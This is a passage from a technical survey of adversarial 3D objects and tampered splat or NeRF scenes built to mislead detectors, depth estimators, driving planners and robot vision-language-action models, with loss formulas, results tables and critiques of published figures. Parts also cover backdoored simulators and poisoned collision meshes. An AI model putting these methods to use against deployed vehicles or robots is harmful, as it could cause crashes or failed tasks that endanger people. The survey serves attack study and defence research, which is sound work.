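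The default attack stops after 50 epochs, when changes to geometry have had most of their effect but changes to appearance have not. Freeing all 14 numbers therefore helps partly by making the attack faster. An attacker who can wait a few more minutes may get much the same result by changing appearance alone. The difference in speed also depends on units, because all 14 numbers share one learning rate, and the same step can be large for a position and small for a colour.

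Changing only the shape of a mesh had little effect in *SABER* and TT3D, whereas changing the "geometry" of splats had a strong effect in 3DGAA. A mesh stays a closed surface when its vertices move slightly, but splats can drift apart, overlap or shrink until the background shows through. The strong effect in 3DGAA may come largely from such changes, which no solid object can undergo.

### One object against two tasks

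Driving systems that rely on cameras also need to know how far away things are. A monocular depth estimator is a network that predicts the distance at every pixel from a single image. Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025), in *BiTAA*, who also worked on 3DGAA, change all 14 numbers to mislead a detector and a depth estimator with the same car. The two main losses are

$$L_{det}=\mathbb{E}_{v,t}\big[-\log(1-p+\delta)\big],\qquad L_{dep}=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{x\in\Omega}\big(\log d(x)-\log d_0(x)-s\beta\big)^2\Big].$$

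In the detection loss, $p$ is the highest confidence in any vehicle box, averaged over views $v$ and random transformations $t$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. In the depth loss, $d_0(x)$ and $d(x)$ are the distances predicted at pixel $x$ for the original and altered car. The sign $s$ sets whether the car should seem farther (+1) or nearer (−1), and $\beta$ sets the size of the shift. At the largest value tested, 0.10, the predicted distance of a car would change from 20 metres to 22.1 or 18.1 metres.

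BiTAA balances the two tasks by adding their losses with equal weight. The depth loss targets a modest, fixed shift instead of the largest possible error, so its gradient fades as the shift approaches the target, leaving the detection loss to drive the optimisation. Two penalties limit changes to the splats' geometry and keep colour changes small and smooth. The geometric penalty subtracts the original quaternion from the new one, so it restrains rotation.

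The tasks could still interfere through $\Omega$, the region where the depth loss applies. BiTAA takes this region from the detector's boxes and skips any view that has no box. If the boxes come from the altered render, hiding the car from the detector switches off the depth loss in that view. Using boxes from the original render would avoid this, but it is unclear from the description which boxes BiTAA uses.

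The attack lowered mAP from 74.68% to 15.03%, according to the main table. (The running text gives 6.05%, but the ablations report 15.35% for the complete method, which is close to the table's figure.) The average relative error in depth rose only from 18.8% to 19.9%, but it is a poor measure of the attack, because pushing a car farther away makes the prediction more accurate if the estimator already places the car too near. The average shift inside $\Omega$ is more informative, and it followed the requested value almost exactly in both directions.

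Zhang and colleagues then switched off one loss at a time to measure how an attack on one task affects the other. Attacks on detection alone raised the relative depth error by an average of 17.1% over nine pairs of models. Attacks on depth alone lowered mAP by an average of 5.6%. They conclude that transfer from detection to depth is about three times as strong as the reverse. But the two percentages measure different things, and the depth loss has no further effect once the shift reaches about 10%, while the detection loss keeps lowering the confidence until it is close to zero.

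The attack on both tasks also disturbed depth less than the attacks on detection alone. The rise from 18.8% to 19.9% is a relative increase of 5.9%, while the smallest increase in the nine detection-only pairs was 6.6%. The depth loss may have kept the shift near its target, where the detection attack alone would have disturbed depth more, or the two experiments may have used different test conditions. Adding the depth loss gives control over the direction of the depth errors, but these results don't show that it makes them larger.

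### What the extra freedom costs

BiTAA's ablation shows how much stronger the attack becomes without the penalties. Parameter drift is a combined measure of how much the splats' parameters have changed.

| Version | mAP under attack | LPIPS | Parameter drift (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 15.35% | 0.540 | 1.77 |
| No colour penalty | 15.04% | 0.544 | 1.80 |
| No shape penalty | 14.16% | 0.561 | 2.55 |
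| Neither penalty | 13.48% | 0.579 | 2.79 |

Removing both penalties lowers mAP by a further 1.9 points and increases the drift by 58%. More freedom strengthens the attack here, but the gain is small. Training with random transformations helped more, lowering mAP from 17.92% to 15.35%. But all four versions could change every splat parameter, so the table doesn't show how well BiTAA would do by changing colour alone.

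It is hard to establish how much naturalness 3DGAA loses. Its reported PSNR of 0.495 decibels implies a typical pixel error of 94% of the full brightness range, whereas two images of unrelated random noise would differ by only about 41%. All the rival methods in the comparison have similarly implausible values, including TT3D, for which Huang and colleagues measured 28 decibels on their own objects. An error in scaling or aligning the images probably affects the whole comparison, so 3DGAA's lead on PSNR is not evidence of realism.

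Fifty volunteers rated how natural the cars looked in images, on a scale from 1 to 10. The unaltered car averaged 9.6, the full attack 7.9 and the appearance-only version 7.1. Letting the attack change the shape as well therefore made the car look more natural, perhaps because the colours needed to change less. But the scale defined 10 as resembling standard vehicle paint or patterns, so a slightly misshapen car with clean paint could score well. Someone walking around the real object would probably be harder to convince.

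The larger drawback is that a reshaped object is harder to manufacture. A new colour pattern needs only paint or a printed wrap, while a new shape needs new body panels, and a maker would first have to turn the cloud of splats into a solid surface. Zhang and colleagues suggest foam, laser-cut parts or a shell for objects whose shape has changed. But the physical trials of both 3DGAA and BiTAA compare textures on miniature cars, so the reshaping remains untested on physical objects.

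## What happens when the object stands in a neural scene that a system drives through?

The attacks described so far lower a model's score on individual images. A driving system uses its camera images to steer and brake, so a missed vehicle could cause a crash or make no difference to the drive. Researchers can find out which by having the whole system drive past the object in a simulator.

### When each action changes the next image

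In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded images that its commands cannot change. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out each command and renders the next image from the camera's new position.

Closing the loop can weaken or strengthen an attack. Suppose that at every step an adversarial object pushes the car 5 centimetres to the left and the driving system corrects a fifth of the car's distance from the lane centre. The car then settles 25 centimetres off centre. If the object works in only one frame, the error shrinks to about half a centimetre within ten steps. But if the unfamiliar view from 25 centimetres off centre stops the system from correcting, the car keeps drifting until it leaves the road.

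Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ widely even without an attack. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), researchers generated dangerous traffic scenarios and used them to train UniAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. UniAD's open-loop error three seconds ahead fell from 16.77 metres to 1.99 on such scenarios. They also tested it in closed loop with NeuroNCAP, a simulator that uses a NeRF to render each new view (*VaViM and VaVAM*, 2025), where its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The two tests use different scenarios, but the gap is still a reason not to judge a driving system by its open-loop errors.

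### Building a surrogate scene

Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues brought adversarial objects into a closed loop in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Conference on Robot Learning, 2023). Their attack has to work in a deployment scene, either a junction in the CARLA simulator or a real room. Neither provides gradients, so they fit a NeRF to images of the scene and optimise the objects inside this surrogate.

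The attack targets a driving policy, here a network that turns a camera image directly into a steering command. The policy was trained for the study to imitate a controller that knows the car's exact position. The car's speed is fixed, so the policy cannot brake.

For the junction, the researchers fit an Instant-NGP radiance field to 1,800 images. They made separate fields of a small car and a fire hydrant, then placed two cars and three hydrants in the scene. A 3D grid stores each object's colours directly, with no colour network and no dependence on viewing direction. The hydrant has about five million adjustable numbers. The grid is coarse, which keeps the textures smooth. The researchers found this low resolution critical for avoiding aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a texture is too fine for the image.

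The renderer draws the scene and each object separately, then compares their depths at every pixel. With $f$ for the nearer of the two and $b$ for the farther, the blended colour is

$$c=\frac{\alpha_f c_f+(1-\alpha_f)\,\alpha_b c_b}{\alpha_f+(1-\alpha_f)\,\alpha_b}.$$

A wall in front of a hydrant therefore hides the hydrant, whereas the pasted car in Li and colleagues' *Adv3D* covered everything it overlapped.

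### Carrying the gradient through the drive

At step $t$, the car has a state $x_t$ made up of its position and heading, which is three numbers. The renderer $h$ produces the image, the policy $\pi$ chooses the steering $u_t$, and a simple model of the car's motion, $f_c$, gives the next state:

$$o_t=h(x_t,\theta),\qquad u_t=\pi(o_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=f_c(x_t,u_t).$$

The attack searches for the object colours $\theta$ that maximise $J=\sum_t \text{CTE}(x_t)$, where the cross-track error (CTE) is the car's distance from its reference path.

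Ordinary backpropagation would have to store the calculations for every ray in every frame until the end of the drive, and long drives would exhaust the memory. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues use the adjoint method from optimal control instead. It simulates the drive once, then works backwards through it with only three extra numbers per step. For this problem, the method amounts to

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\partial\,\text{CTE}}{\partial x_t}+\Big(\frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t+1},\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\sum_t\Big(\frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t+1}.$$

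The vector $\lambda_t$ measures how much the total error would change if the car were shifted or turned slightly at step $t$. It gives early mistakes more weight. If the car moves one metre per step, a steering error of 0.01 radians carries it another centimetre off course at every later step. This adds 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 centimetres to the total error when ten steps are left, but only 3 when two are left. The earlier frame therefore has about 18 times as much influence on the texture.

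However, the gradient leaves out how a steering error changes the camera's next view and so affects later steering. The researchers block this path in the backward pass because it made the loss too uneven to optimise. Their simulated drives include this feedback, but the gradient doesn't account for how a new texture would change it.

### From the surrogate scene to the deployment scene

The researchers attacked three routes through the junction, with 50 optimisation steps per attack and five random starts per route. For comparison, they took the best of 50 random textures. The table gives the average total cross-track error, but the paper doesn't state the unit.

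| Route | No attack, CARLA | Optimised, surrogate scene | Optimised, CARLA | Random, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 1,193 |
| Right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 1,476 |
| Left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 1,158 |

In CARLA, the optimised objects increased the error by 46% to 60%, while random textures had a much smaller effect. Only 28% to 45% of the added error remained after the transfer, measured against the unattacked drives in CARLA.

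Two features of the design probably made the transfer easier. First, the researchers inserted the objects into CARLA's images by comparing depths, as they had in the surrogate scene, so the surroundings changed but the objects apparently remained neural renders. Second, they had trained the policy on 60,000 images from the surrogate scene as well as 120,000 from CARLA, so that it wouldn't fail merely because the NeRF looked slightly different. This training also taught the policy to treat the two kinds of image alike, and an attacker could not train someone else's car this way.

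In the real-world test, a small robot car drove around a square track marked with tape in a room. The researchers fit the surrogate scene to 2,161 phone images and optimised the colours of a cube at one corner. The attack was sensitive to the car's exact position, so they optimised over several random starting poses.

| Test | Random texture | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate scene | 34 | 157 |
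| Texture overlaid on the camera feed | 46 | 248 |
| Texture shown on a real monitor | 47 | 76 |

Without an attack, the error was 48. Only the monitor test put the texture physically in front of the camera, and its results varied widely, with a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of 48. A few runs far off the track and several nearly normal ones would produce these figures, and the researchers report that the car left the track only occasionally. They suspect that the monitor altered the colours. The test also avoided the difficulties of printing colours on a solid object and lighting it, because the screen was flat and emitted its own light.

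Surprisingly, the overlay had a stronger effect than the surrogate scene itself. *ALLUDE* (2026), which presents a system for testing attacks in simulators, warns that misplacing a patch by a couple of pixels can change its appearance from frame to frame and exaggerate its effect. The robot experiment placed its overlay by tracking the positions of the car and the target, so such errors may have contributed.

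Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues claim transfer only "provided the learned surrogate scene is sufficiently close to the deployment scene", but they don't measure how close it has to be. They could have tested this by fitting surrogate scenes to progressively fewer photographs and recording how much of the attack's effect transferred each time.

They also tested retraining as a defence, which helped against both the original attacks and new ones but did not stop all the new ones. After they fine-tuned the policy on 24,000 frames containing the adversarial objects, it stayed close to its normal path on all three routes under the same attacks. They then optimised new objects, including their positions, against a policy retrained on a wider set of examples. On the right turn, the error still rose from 1,648 to 2,707. The new objects had no effect on the straight route, and on the left turn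 they were no more effective than random ones.

In a last experiment, the researchers replaced the neural objects with meshes, rendered them with the differentiable renderer PyTorch3D and optimised them directly against CARLA's backgrounds. The errors were 1,647, 1,727 and 3,397, broadly similar to those of the neural objects in CARLA. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mesh textures did not have to transfer to a new scene. Still, it suggests that NeRF was useful here mainly for copying the surroundings, and that the objects could have been meshes.

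### Vehicle shapes that disturb a LiDAR system

In the other *Adv3D*, Sarva and colleagues worked with the self-driving company Waabi to run closed-loop attacks on systems that rely on LiDAR, for which shape matters more than colour. They reconstructed 100 stretches of real highway driving, each 20 seconds long, and changed the shape of the closest vehicle ahead.

Most of their method is not neural:

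| Part | How it works | Neural? |
|---|---|---|
| Road and traffic | Small surface patches built from LiDAR points, plus ready-made vehicle models | No |
| LiDAR simulation | Rays traced from the sensor to these surfaces | No |
| Vehicle shape | Three numbers that summarise how vehicle models differ, plus width and length | No |
| Search | Bayesian optimisation, usually with 100 simulated drives | No |
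| Detection and prediction | Trained networks | Yes |
| Planning | Rules that choose the safest and most comfortable of many candidate paths | No |

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next shape to try. It needs no gradients, but works best with few parameters. In one scenario, the researchers let the search move each of a mesh's 252 vertices separately. Shifts of up to 20 centimetres did not lower the detector's average precision at all. Matching the five-parameter attack required shifts of about a metre, which made the vehicle look unrealistic.

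To test whether closed-loop optimisation matters, Sarva and colleagues also optimised shapes while the car followed its recorded route, then tested them in closed loop. On their first system, these open-loop shapes left average precision at 88.3%, about the same as the 88.2% without an attack. Shapes optimised in closed loop lowered it to 80.1% and raised the car's average sideways acceleration from 0.194 to 0.265 m/s². The advantage was less clear on their second system, which predicts occupied space instead of boxes. Open-loop shapes raised jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from 0.315 to 0.424 m/s³, and closed-loop shapes raised it to 0.431.

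In another experiment, they compared attacks on separate parts of the first system over ten scenarios:

| Attack objective | Average precision | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.7% | 0.261 | 0.294 |
| Detection only | 69.6% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| Planning only | 86.7% | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| Detection, prediction and planning | 75.4% | 0.411 | 0.410 |

The attack on detection alone caused the largest loss of precision but barely affected the driving. The attack on planning had the opposite effect. Large drops in a detector's mAP, like those that adversarial cars and camouflage cause, are therefore weak evidence that a car would drive dangerously.

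This study can't establish how dangerous the shapes are either, because it measures comfort rather than collisions. Sarva and colleagues explain that collisions are hard to provoke on these highways because the surrounding vehicles don't change their behaviour. The average sideways acceleration was 0.265 m/s², under 3% of gravity, though some manoeuvres were sharper.

The shapes also do not have to be very unusual. In one scenario, the optimised shape lowered the detector's average precision from 98.7% to 50.3%, and the most damaging of the 746 existing vehicle models in the researchers' library lowered it almost as much, to 52.7%. However, only the optimised shape made the ride less smooth.

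### Splat scenes and end-to-end planners

3DGS scenes would suit closed-loop attacks well because they render quickly, supply gradients and can reproduce real streets. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train driving policies by trial and error, and *DecoupleGS* (2026) presents an interactive splat simulator for testing end-to-end driving systems. But nobody appears to have published an experiment that optimises an object inside a 3DGS driving scene against an end-to-end planner. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 combines only some of these elements.

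The attack by Cui and colleagues on BEVFormer comes close to this setup in its rendering, since it optimises an object made of flat splats. Sending the gradient back through the detector's memory of earlier frames made the attack stronger and consistent over time. But the detector does not steer the car, so the loop remains open. They leave tests of manufactured objects with real cameras and LiDAR to future work.

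*Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives from the NAVSIM collection, rather than a splat scene, to optimise adversarial patches against four end-to-end planners. On one drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four. Averaged over many drives, however, collisions for the planner GTRS-Dense changed by at most 3.7%. A random patch also had a 100% success rate on one of the four planners without changing the collision rate, so the success rate alone was misleading.

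*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) uses a mesh renderer to design a fixed camouflage for a vehicle beside the attacked car's path. The researchers optimise the pattern so that, as the car approaches, the detected box drifts steadily as though the vehicle were moving. This can make the planner react to a manoeuvre that isn't happening. Real paint can produce this drift because the changing viewing angle brings different parts of the pattern into view.

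*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) does test UniAD and another planner, VAD, in closed loop, but its adversarial vehicles cause trouble through their driving rather than their appearance. Both planners performed well in ordinary traffic and noticeably worse among these vehicles.

An experiment that combines these elements will need a carefully chosen baseline. In *CriticalScenes*, the unmodified UniAD crashed in 90.2% of NeuroNCAP's frontal scenarios, so an adversarial texture could add at most 9.8 percentage points. SparseDrive, another planner, crashed in 52.7% of all scenarios. A more informative experiment would use scenarios that the planner usually completes without crashing and repeat each drive with the same object in ordinary paint.

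### A mesh renderer inside a robot simulator

An attacker doesn't need a neural scene if an ordinary simulator already models the place. But most simulators can't supply gradients, and a texture optimised in a separate renderer can look different once it is in the simulator. *UNDREAM* (Phute et al., 2025) reports that this mismatch weakens attacks, and responds by connecting the game engine Unreal to a differentiable renderer.

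*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms. It attacks vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. MuJoCo simulates the physics and renders the scene. At every step, the differentiable mesh renderer Nvdiffrast redraws the target object with the same pose, camera and lighting, and the attack pastes this render over the original. The gradient passes only through Nvdiffrast's render of the object.

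With $c$ for the vertex colours, the untargeted attack maximises

$$\sum_t w_t\,\big\lVert \pi(O_t(c))-a_t^{*}\big\rVert_2,$$

averaged over several camera views. Here $O_t(c)$ is the image with the altered object, and $a_t^*$ is the action that the model $\pi$ would choose if the object were unaltered. The weight $w_t$ is higher when the features of the image change quickly or abruptly, such as when the gripper closes. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues calculate a frame's influence from the motion of the car, whereas Chen and colleagues estimate it from changes in the image and don't send gradients through the physics. The tests still run in closed loop, because every wrong movement changes what the camera sees next.

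The table gives the average share of failed tasks over the four task groups in LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms.

| Model | No attack | Random noise on the texture | Optimised on one frame | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 69.0% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 63.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 52.6% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 45.4% | 69.3% |

The highest failure rate, 96.7%, comes from a targeted attack on OpenVLA in tasks that test spatial reasoning. OpenVLA failed 15.6% of these tasks without an attack, so the texture added 81 percentage points. Optimising on a single frame causes most of the failures, and using the whole sequence adds another 12 to 24 points.

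Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of switching renderers, which the surrogate-scene experiment did not isolate. Drawing the unaltered object with Nvdiffrast instead of MuJoCo raised OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. The attack depended on aligning the two renderers, dropping from 88.1% to 65.8% without matched geometry and to 76.8% without matched lighting.

Chen and colleagues use vertex colours to reduce overfitting, although Huang and colleagues had blamed vertex colours for it. The two positions are compatible because Chen and colleagues compare vertex colours with a texture image that has many more pixels than the mesh has vertices. Using vertex colours raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 82.9% to 88.1%.

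The physical test used 3D-printed objects and a real robot arm, which attempted each task 100 times. The arm failed about 67% of the tasks when the objects stood at shifted positions, compared with 50% to 57% for flat patches optimised over random transformations. These rates include any tasks that the arm would have failed with ordinary objects.

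## Which splat attacks exist only in the file?

PGA changes only the part of a splat's colour that looks the same from every side, because paint can't reproduce the rest. If the victim uses the splat file itself, an attacker doesn't need that restriction and can use colours that no painted car could show. People share reconstructed scenes online, and developers can render them to train or test a vision model.

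### Two colours from one splat

Two of a splat's spherical harmonic coefficients per colour channel are enough to hide a second colour. Let $z$ be the vertical part of the direction from the camera to the splat, which is 0 for a camera at the same height and −1 for one directly overhead. If every other coefficient is zero, the red value is

$$c = 0.5 + 0.282\,k_0 + 0.489\,z\,k_1 .$$

Suppose the splat on the bonnet of a red car should have a red value of 0.8 from the side but 0.3, the value of grey asphalt, from above. The side view requires $k_0 = 0.3/0.282 \approx 1.06$, and the overhead view requires $k_1 = 0.5/0.489 \approx 1.02$. With suitable coefficients for green and blue, the bonnet looks red from a pedestrian's viewpoint and grey from a drone above it.

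The colour changes gradually between the two views. Higher-order coefficients can keep more of the change close to the overhead direction, as with the third-order formula $0.8+0.5z^3$:

| Camera's angle above the horizon | 0° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value, first order | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Red value, third order | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

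Even so, low-order spherical harmonics can't represent an abrupt change, as Hahlbohm, Condor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compact Neural Appearance Models for Efficient Gaussian Splatting*. Some views therefore always show a mixture.

Matt paint can't do this, because it scatters light roughly equally in all directions. Gloss paint adds reflections that move with the viewer, but these reflections show the lamps and surroundings, and a painter can't choose a separate picture for each direction. Turning the splats into an ordinary printed texture therefore loses the hidden colour.

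### CLOAK and DAGGER

*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CLOAK, an attack that uses view-dependent colour and in which the attacker controls only the training images. The researchers rendered a car in Blender from 210 viewpoints. The car looked normal in 110 images, had a road texture in 80 overhead images, and showed a stop sign in 20 images taken from directly behind. Ordinary 3DGS training then fitted one set of splats to all 210 images.

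The detector YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views. The two sets of views differ in viewpoint as well as texture, and there is no control with an unaltered car seen from above. In *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, YOLOv8's average precision on three unaltered cars seen from overhead was only 0.31 to 0.47. A road texture lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.11. The texture therefore has a large effect, but YOLOv8 would probably have missed the car in many of CLOAK's 80 overhead views even without it.

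DAGGER, the other attack in the 2025 vulnerability paper, requires access to both the finished splat file and the detector's weights. It applies projected gradient descent, a standard method for making adversarial images, directly to the splats:

$$\Theta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\lVert\Theta-\Theta_0\rVert\le\epsilon}\big(\Theta_t+\eta\,\nabla_\Theta\,\ell(M(R(\Theta_t)),y)\big).$$

Here $R$ is the renderer, $M$ is the detector, and $\ell$ is an objective that rises as the attack gets closer to its aim. After each step of size $\eta$, the projection $\Pi$ pulls the parameters $\Theta$ back to within a distance $\epsilon$ of their original values $\Theta_0$. The method could change any property of a splat, but Hull and colleagues changed only the spherical harmonic coefficients of the target object and blocked the gradients to the rest of the scene.

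With $\epsilon$ set to 5, Faster R-CNN labelled a car as a person with more than 70% confidence after eleven steps. Other examples include a car labelled as an elephant and a stop sign labelled as a train. DAGGER's loop is much like PGA's, but it optimises the colours for particular viewpoints and doesn't try to make them paintable. The experiments give example pictures, not success rates over many views, and don't test the altered objects on a second detector.

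### Editing a finished scene

ComplicitSplat needs neither the original photographs nor any access to the detector. The attacker starts with a downloaded scene and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a range of viewing directions, such as those within a certain angle of directly overhead.
2. Render about 25 views in that range.
3. Edit them with an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, using a text prompt that asks for a car covered in grass, for example.
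4. Train the splats further on a mixture of edited views and unedited renders from other directions.
5. Replace the edited views at intervals with new edits of the current scene.

The training minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{c\in C_{\text{adv}}}L\big(I_\theta(c),\tilde x_c\big)+\beta\sum_{c\in C_{\text{ben}}}L\big(I_\theta(c),I_0(c)\big),$$

where $L$ is the usual 3DGS training loss, $I_\theta(c)$ is the current render from camera $c$, $\tilde x_c$ is the edited picture and $I_0(c)$ is the original render. The weight $\alpha$ is between 10 and 25, and $\beta$ is 1. The whole process takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor.

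The second sum is necessary because an edit spreads to neighbouring views. Hull and colleagues use second-order spherical harmonics. With plain gradient descent on these coefficients, a step that changes a splat's colour by one unit in one view changes it in a view at an angle $\gamma$ by

$$r(\gamma)=\tfrac19\Big[1+3\cos\gamma+\tfrac52\big(3\cos^2\gamma-1\big)\Big],$$

which is 0.75 units at 30 degrees and still 0.21 at 60. When the researchers removed the second sum, the views of a horse just outside the chosen range had an LPIPS distance of 0.363 from the original, compared with 0.065 for the full method. They describe this drift as strongest near the boundary, but a couch in the same experiment changed more in distant views (0.334) than in nearby ones (0.178). The unedited renders therefore protect the whole object, not just the edge of the chosen range.

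### Results on six detectors

The scenes came from Blender, the researchers' own captures of real objects, and public downloads. Besides altering cars and stop signs, the edits removed a lemon from a fruit bowl, turned a horse into a zebra and gave a statue a gold surface. The main measurements cover a car seen from above and a stop sign seen from the ground. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only views in which a detector found the original object.

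| Edit | ASR over all detectors | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 65.4% | 42.9% (YOLOv3) | 98.0% (YOLOv8) |
| Car as road | 50.7% | 11.1% (YOLOv3) | 100% (YOLOv8) |
| Stop sign as clock | 58.6% | 48.0% (YOLOv3) | 83.8% (Faster R-CNN) |
| Stop sign as soccer ball | 40.3% | 19.5% (YOLOv3) | 51.8% (YOLOv11) |

The other two detectors were YOLOv5 and the transformer-based DETR. The overall rates pool the views, so a detector that finds more of the original objects counts for more. Weighting all six detectors equally would raise the rates for the car to 71% as grass and 59% as road. The attack was weaker on a real car the researchers captured themselves. The detectors' average precision fell from a mean of 0.55 to 0.35 on that car, compared with a fall from 0.53 to 0.20 on a synthetic car disguised as grass.

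ComplicitSplat replaces the object's appearance instead of searching for a pattern that exploits a detector's weaknesses, so these rates don't measure the transfer of an adversarial texture. A person shown a render of a grass-covered car might miss the car too, and a detector that reports a clock where the render shows a clock is correct. Success across several detectors is therefore good evidence that the edit survives in the splats, but weak evidence that the detectors share a flaw.

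It is also unclear whether the overhead attack needs view-dependent colour. Hull and colleagues repeated the grass attack with only zero-order coefficients, which give each splat the same colour in every direction. The mean of the detectors' average precision under attack was 0.23, close to the 0.20 with second-order coefficients. They argue that the higher orders conceal the edit from other directions, which is plausible, but they don't report how the zero-order car looked from the ground. An overhead camera mostly sees the roof and bonnet, which an attacker could paint green on a real car. View-dependent colour matters most for surfaces visible in both the normal and the adversarial views.

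### The 97.5% and 93.9% figures

ComplicitSplat is reported to keep 97.5% of its effectiveness against one defence, DEGauss, and 93.9% against another, *DefenseSplat* (2026). These are not success rates. They are 100% minus the share of lost detections that each defence restored:

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{\text{defended}-\text{attacked}}{\text{original}-\text{attacked}}.$$

Averaged over six edits, the detectors found the object in 70.1% of the original views and 25.6% of the attacked ones. DEGauss raised the rate to 26.7%, which restores 1.1 of the 44.5 lost points, or 2.5%. *DefenseSplat* raised it to 28.3%, restoring 6.1% of the loss.

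| Edit | Original | Attacked | With DefenseSplat | With DEGauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 52.8% | 24.8% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| Car as road | 52.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Stop sign as clock | 82.5% | 26.3% | 32.7% | 42.6% |
| Stop sign as ball | 82.5% | 28.8% | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| Chair as flooring | 82.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Horse as zebra | 64.4% | 34.6% | 32.6% | 42.9% |

DEGauss's average is close to zero largely because opposite results cancel out. DEGauss restored over half of the lost detections for the stop sign disguised as a ball, but made both cars harder to detect than the attack alone did. Excluding the two car edits, the average is about 26%. Testing protected but unattacked cars would show whether the protection itself hides them.

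Neither defence was well suited to this attack. DefenseSplat removes fine detail from images before training a new scene on them, to counter small perturbations that inflate the number of splats. A layer of grass over a whole car would probably survive this filter because it is a large-scale change. DEGauss alters a scene before publication so that later attempts to edit it go wrong. Neither defence had public code, so Hull and colleagues wrote their own versions and checked them against the published results. More simply, the scene's creator could sign the file cryptographically, which would expose later changes but would not help if the creator were the attacker.

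### Tampered scenes as a threat

In ComplicitSplat, an attacker alters a shared 3D scene that other people then use to train or test their models. Hull and colleagues explicitly leave printed objects out of scope. Scenes on public sites often come without their source photographs, so users have little to compare them with. Someone with the original file could find the changes even outside the attacker's chosen views, where renders of the car differed from the original by a typical pixel error of about 5% of the brightness range.

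A real drone would photograph the real car, whatever the file contains, so this attack would not hide a car from overhead surveillance, although the paper suggests it could. Tampering with a test scene could make a good detector look unreliable, or lead its developers to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Tampering with training data could do more lasting harm if a model learned from images of grass labeled "car". The experiments did not test this, because they used detectors that were already trained.

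Other kinds of tampering provide better evidence of harm outside the simulator. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) altered an object's collision mesh, the simplified shape simulators use to calculate contact, but not its visible shape. Robot policies trained on these objects succeeded in 89% of simulated pick-up attempts. Their success rate fell by 56 percentage points when the researchers restored the correct collision mesh, and the attack caused an average drop of 62 points on real hardware with three objects. On one simulator's public repository, outside contributors had supplied 2,268 of the 3,358 models, with more than 4.29 million downloads. The platforms' published review rules covered malware, copyright and file formats, but not whether an object's collision mesh matched its visible shape.

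*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a related attack in which a malicious simulator trains a robot to respond to a hidden trigger. When the trigger was present, a real wheeled robot accelerated forwards and almost never turned. Both studies make it plausible that a tampered splat scene could affect a deployed system, but neither involves view-dependent colour.

Another group of attacks corrupts the input photographs so that the reconstruction goes wrong. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) targets networks that predict splats directly from a few photographs. Changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels raised the LPIPS error of one such network, DepthSplat, from 0.228 to as much as 0.581. *IPA-NeRF* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes small changes to a NeRF's training photographs so that it shows a false image from one chosen viewpoint. *StealthAttack*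 (2025) and *GaussTrap* (Hong and Yu, 2025) have similar aims with 3DGS. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*, Horváth and Józsa (2023) added and removed objects in the output of IBRNet, a network that renders new scenes without retraining, but they mostly succeeded only when they altered a large majority of the source photographs. All these attacks target the reconstruction, and the researchers measure success by comparing images. CLOAK also alters training images, but the 3DGS software reproduces them as intended, and the target is the detector that later views the scene.

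## How does a radiance field or splat model become an object that can be made?

To make a real adversarial object, a printer or paint shop needs a surface and one colour for every point on it. A radiance field or splat model contains neither, even if its renders show a solid, painted car. Each step in producing the surface can discard part of what misled the vision model.

### Why there is no surface to print

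A radiance field has a density at every point in space. The density usually rises steeply at the edge of a solid object, but it doesn't jump from empty to solid, so the object has no exact boundary. Suppose the density near a car door rises steadily from 0 to 5 per centimetre over a depth of 2 centimetres. If we count anything denser than 1 as solid, the surface lies 0.4 centimetres into this layer. With a threshold of 2.5, it lies 1 centimetre in, and both surfaces give a believable door.

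The choice of threshold can change the print's colour, because a print leaves out all the matter in front of the chosen surface. In the original render, that matter supplies 71% of the pixel's colour with the threshold at 2.5, and 18% with the threshold at 1. The omission does no harm if the whole layer has one colour. But if an attack has given different colours to different depths, the print won't match the render that fooled the model.

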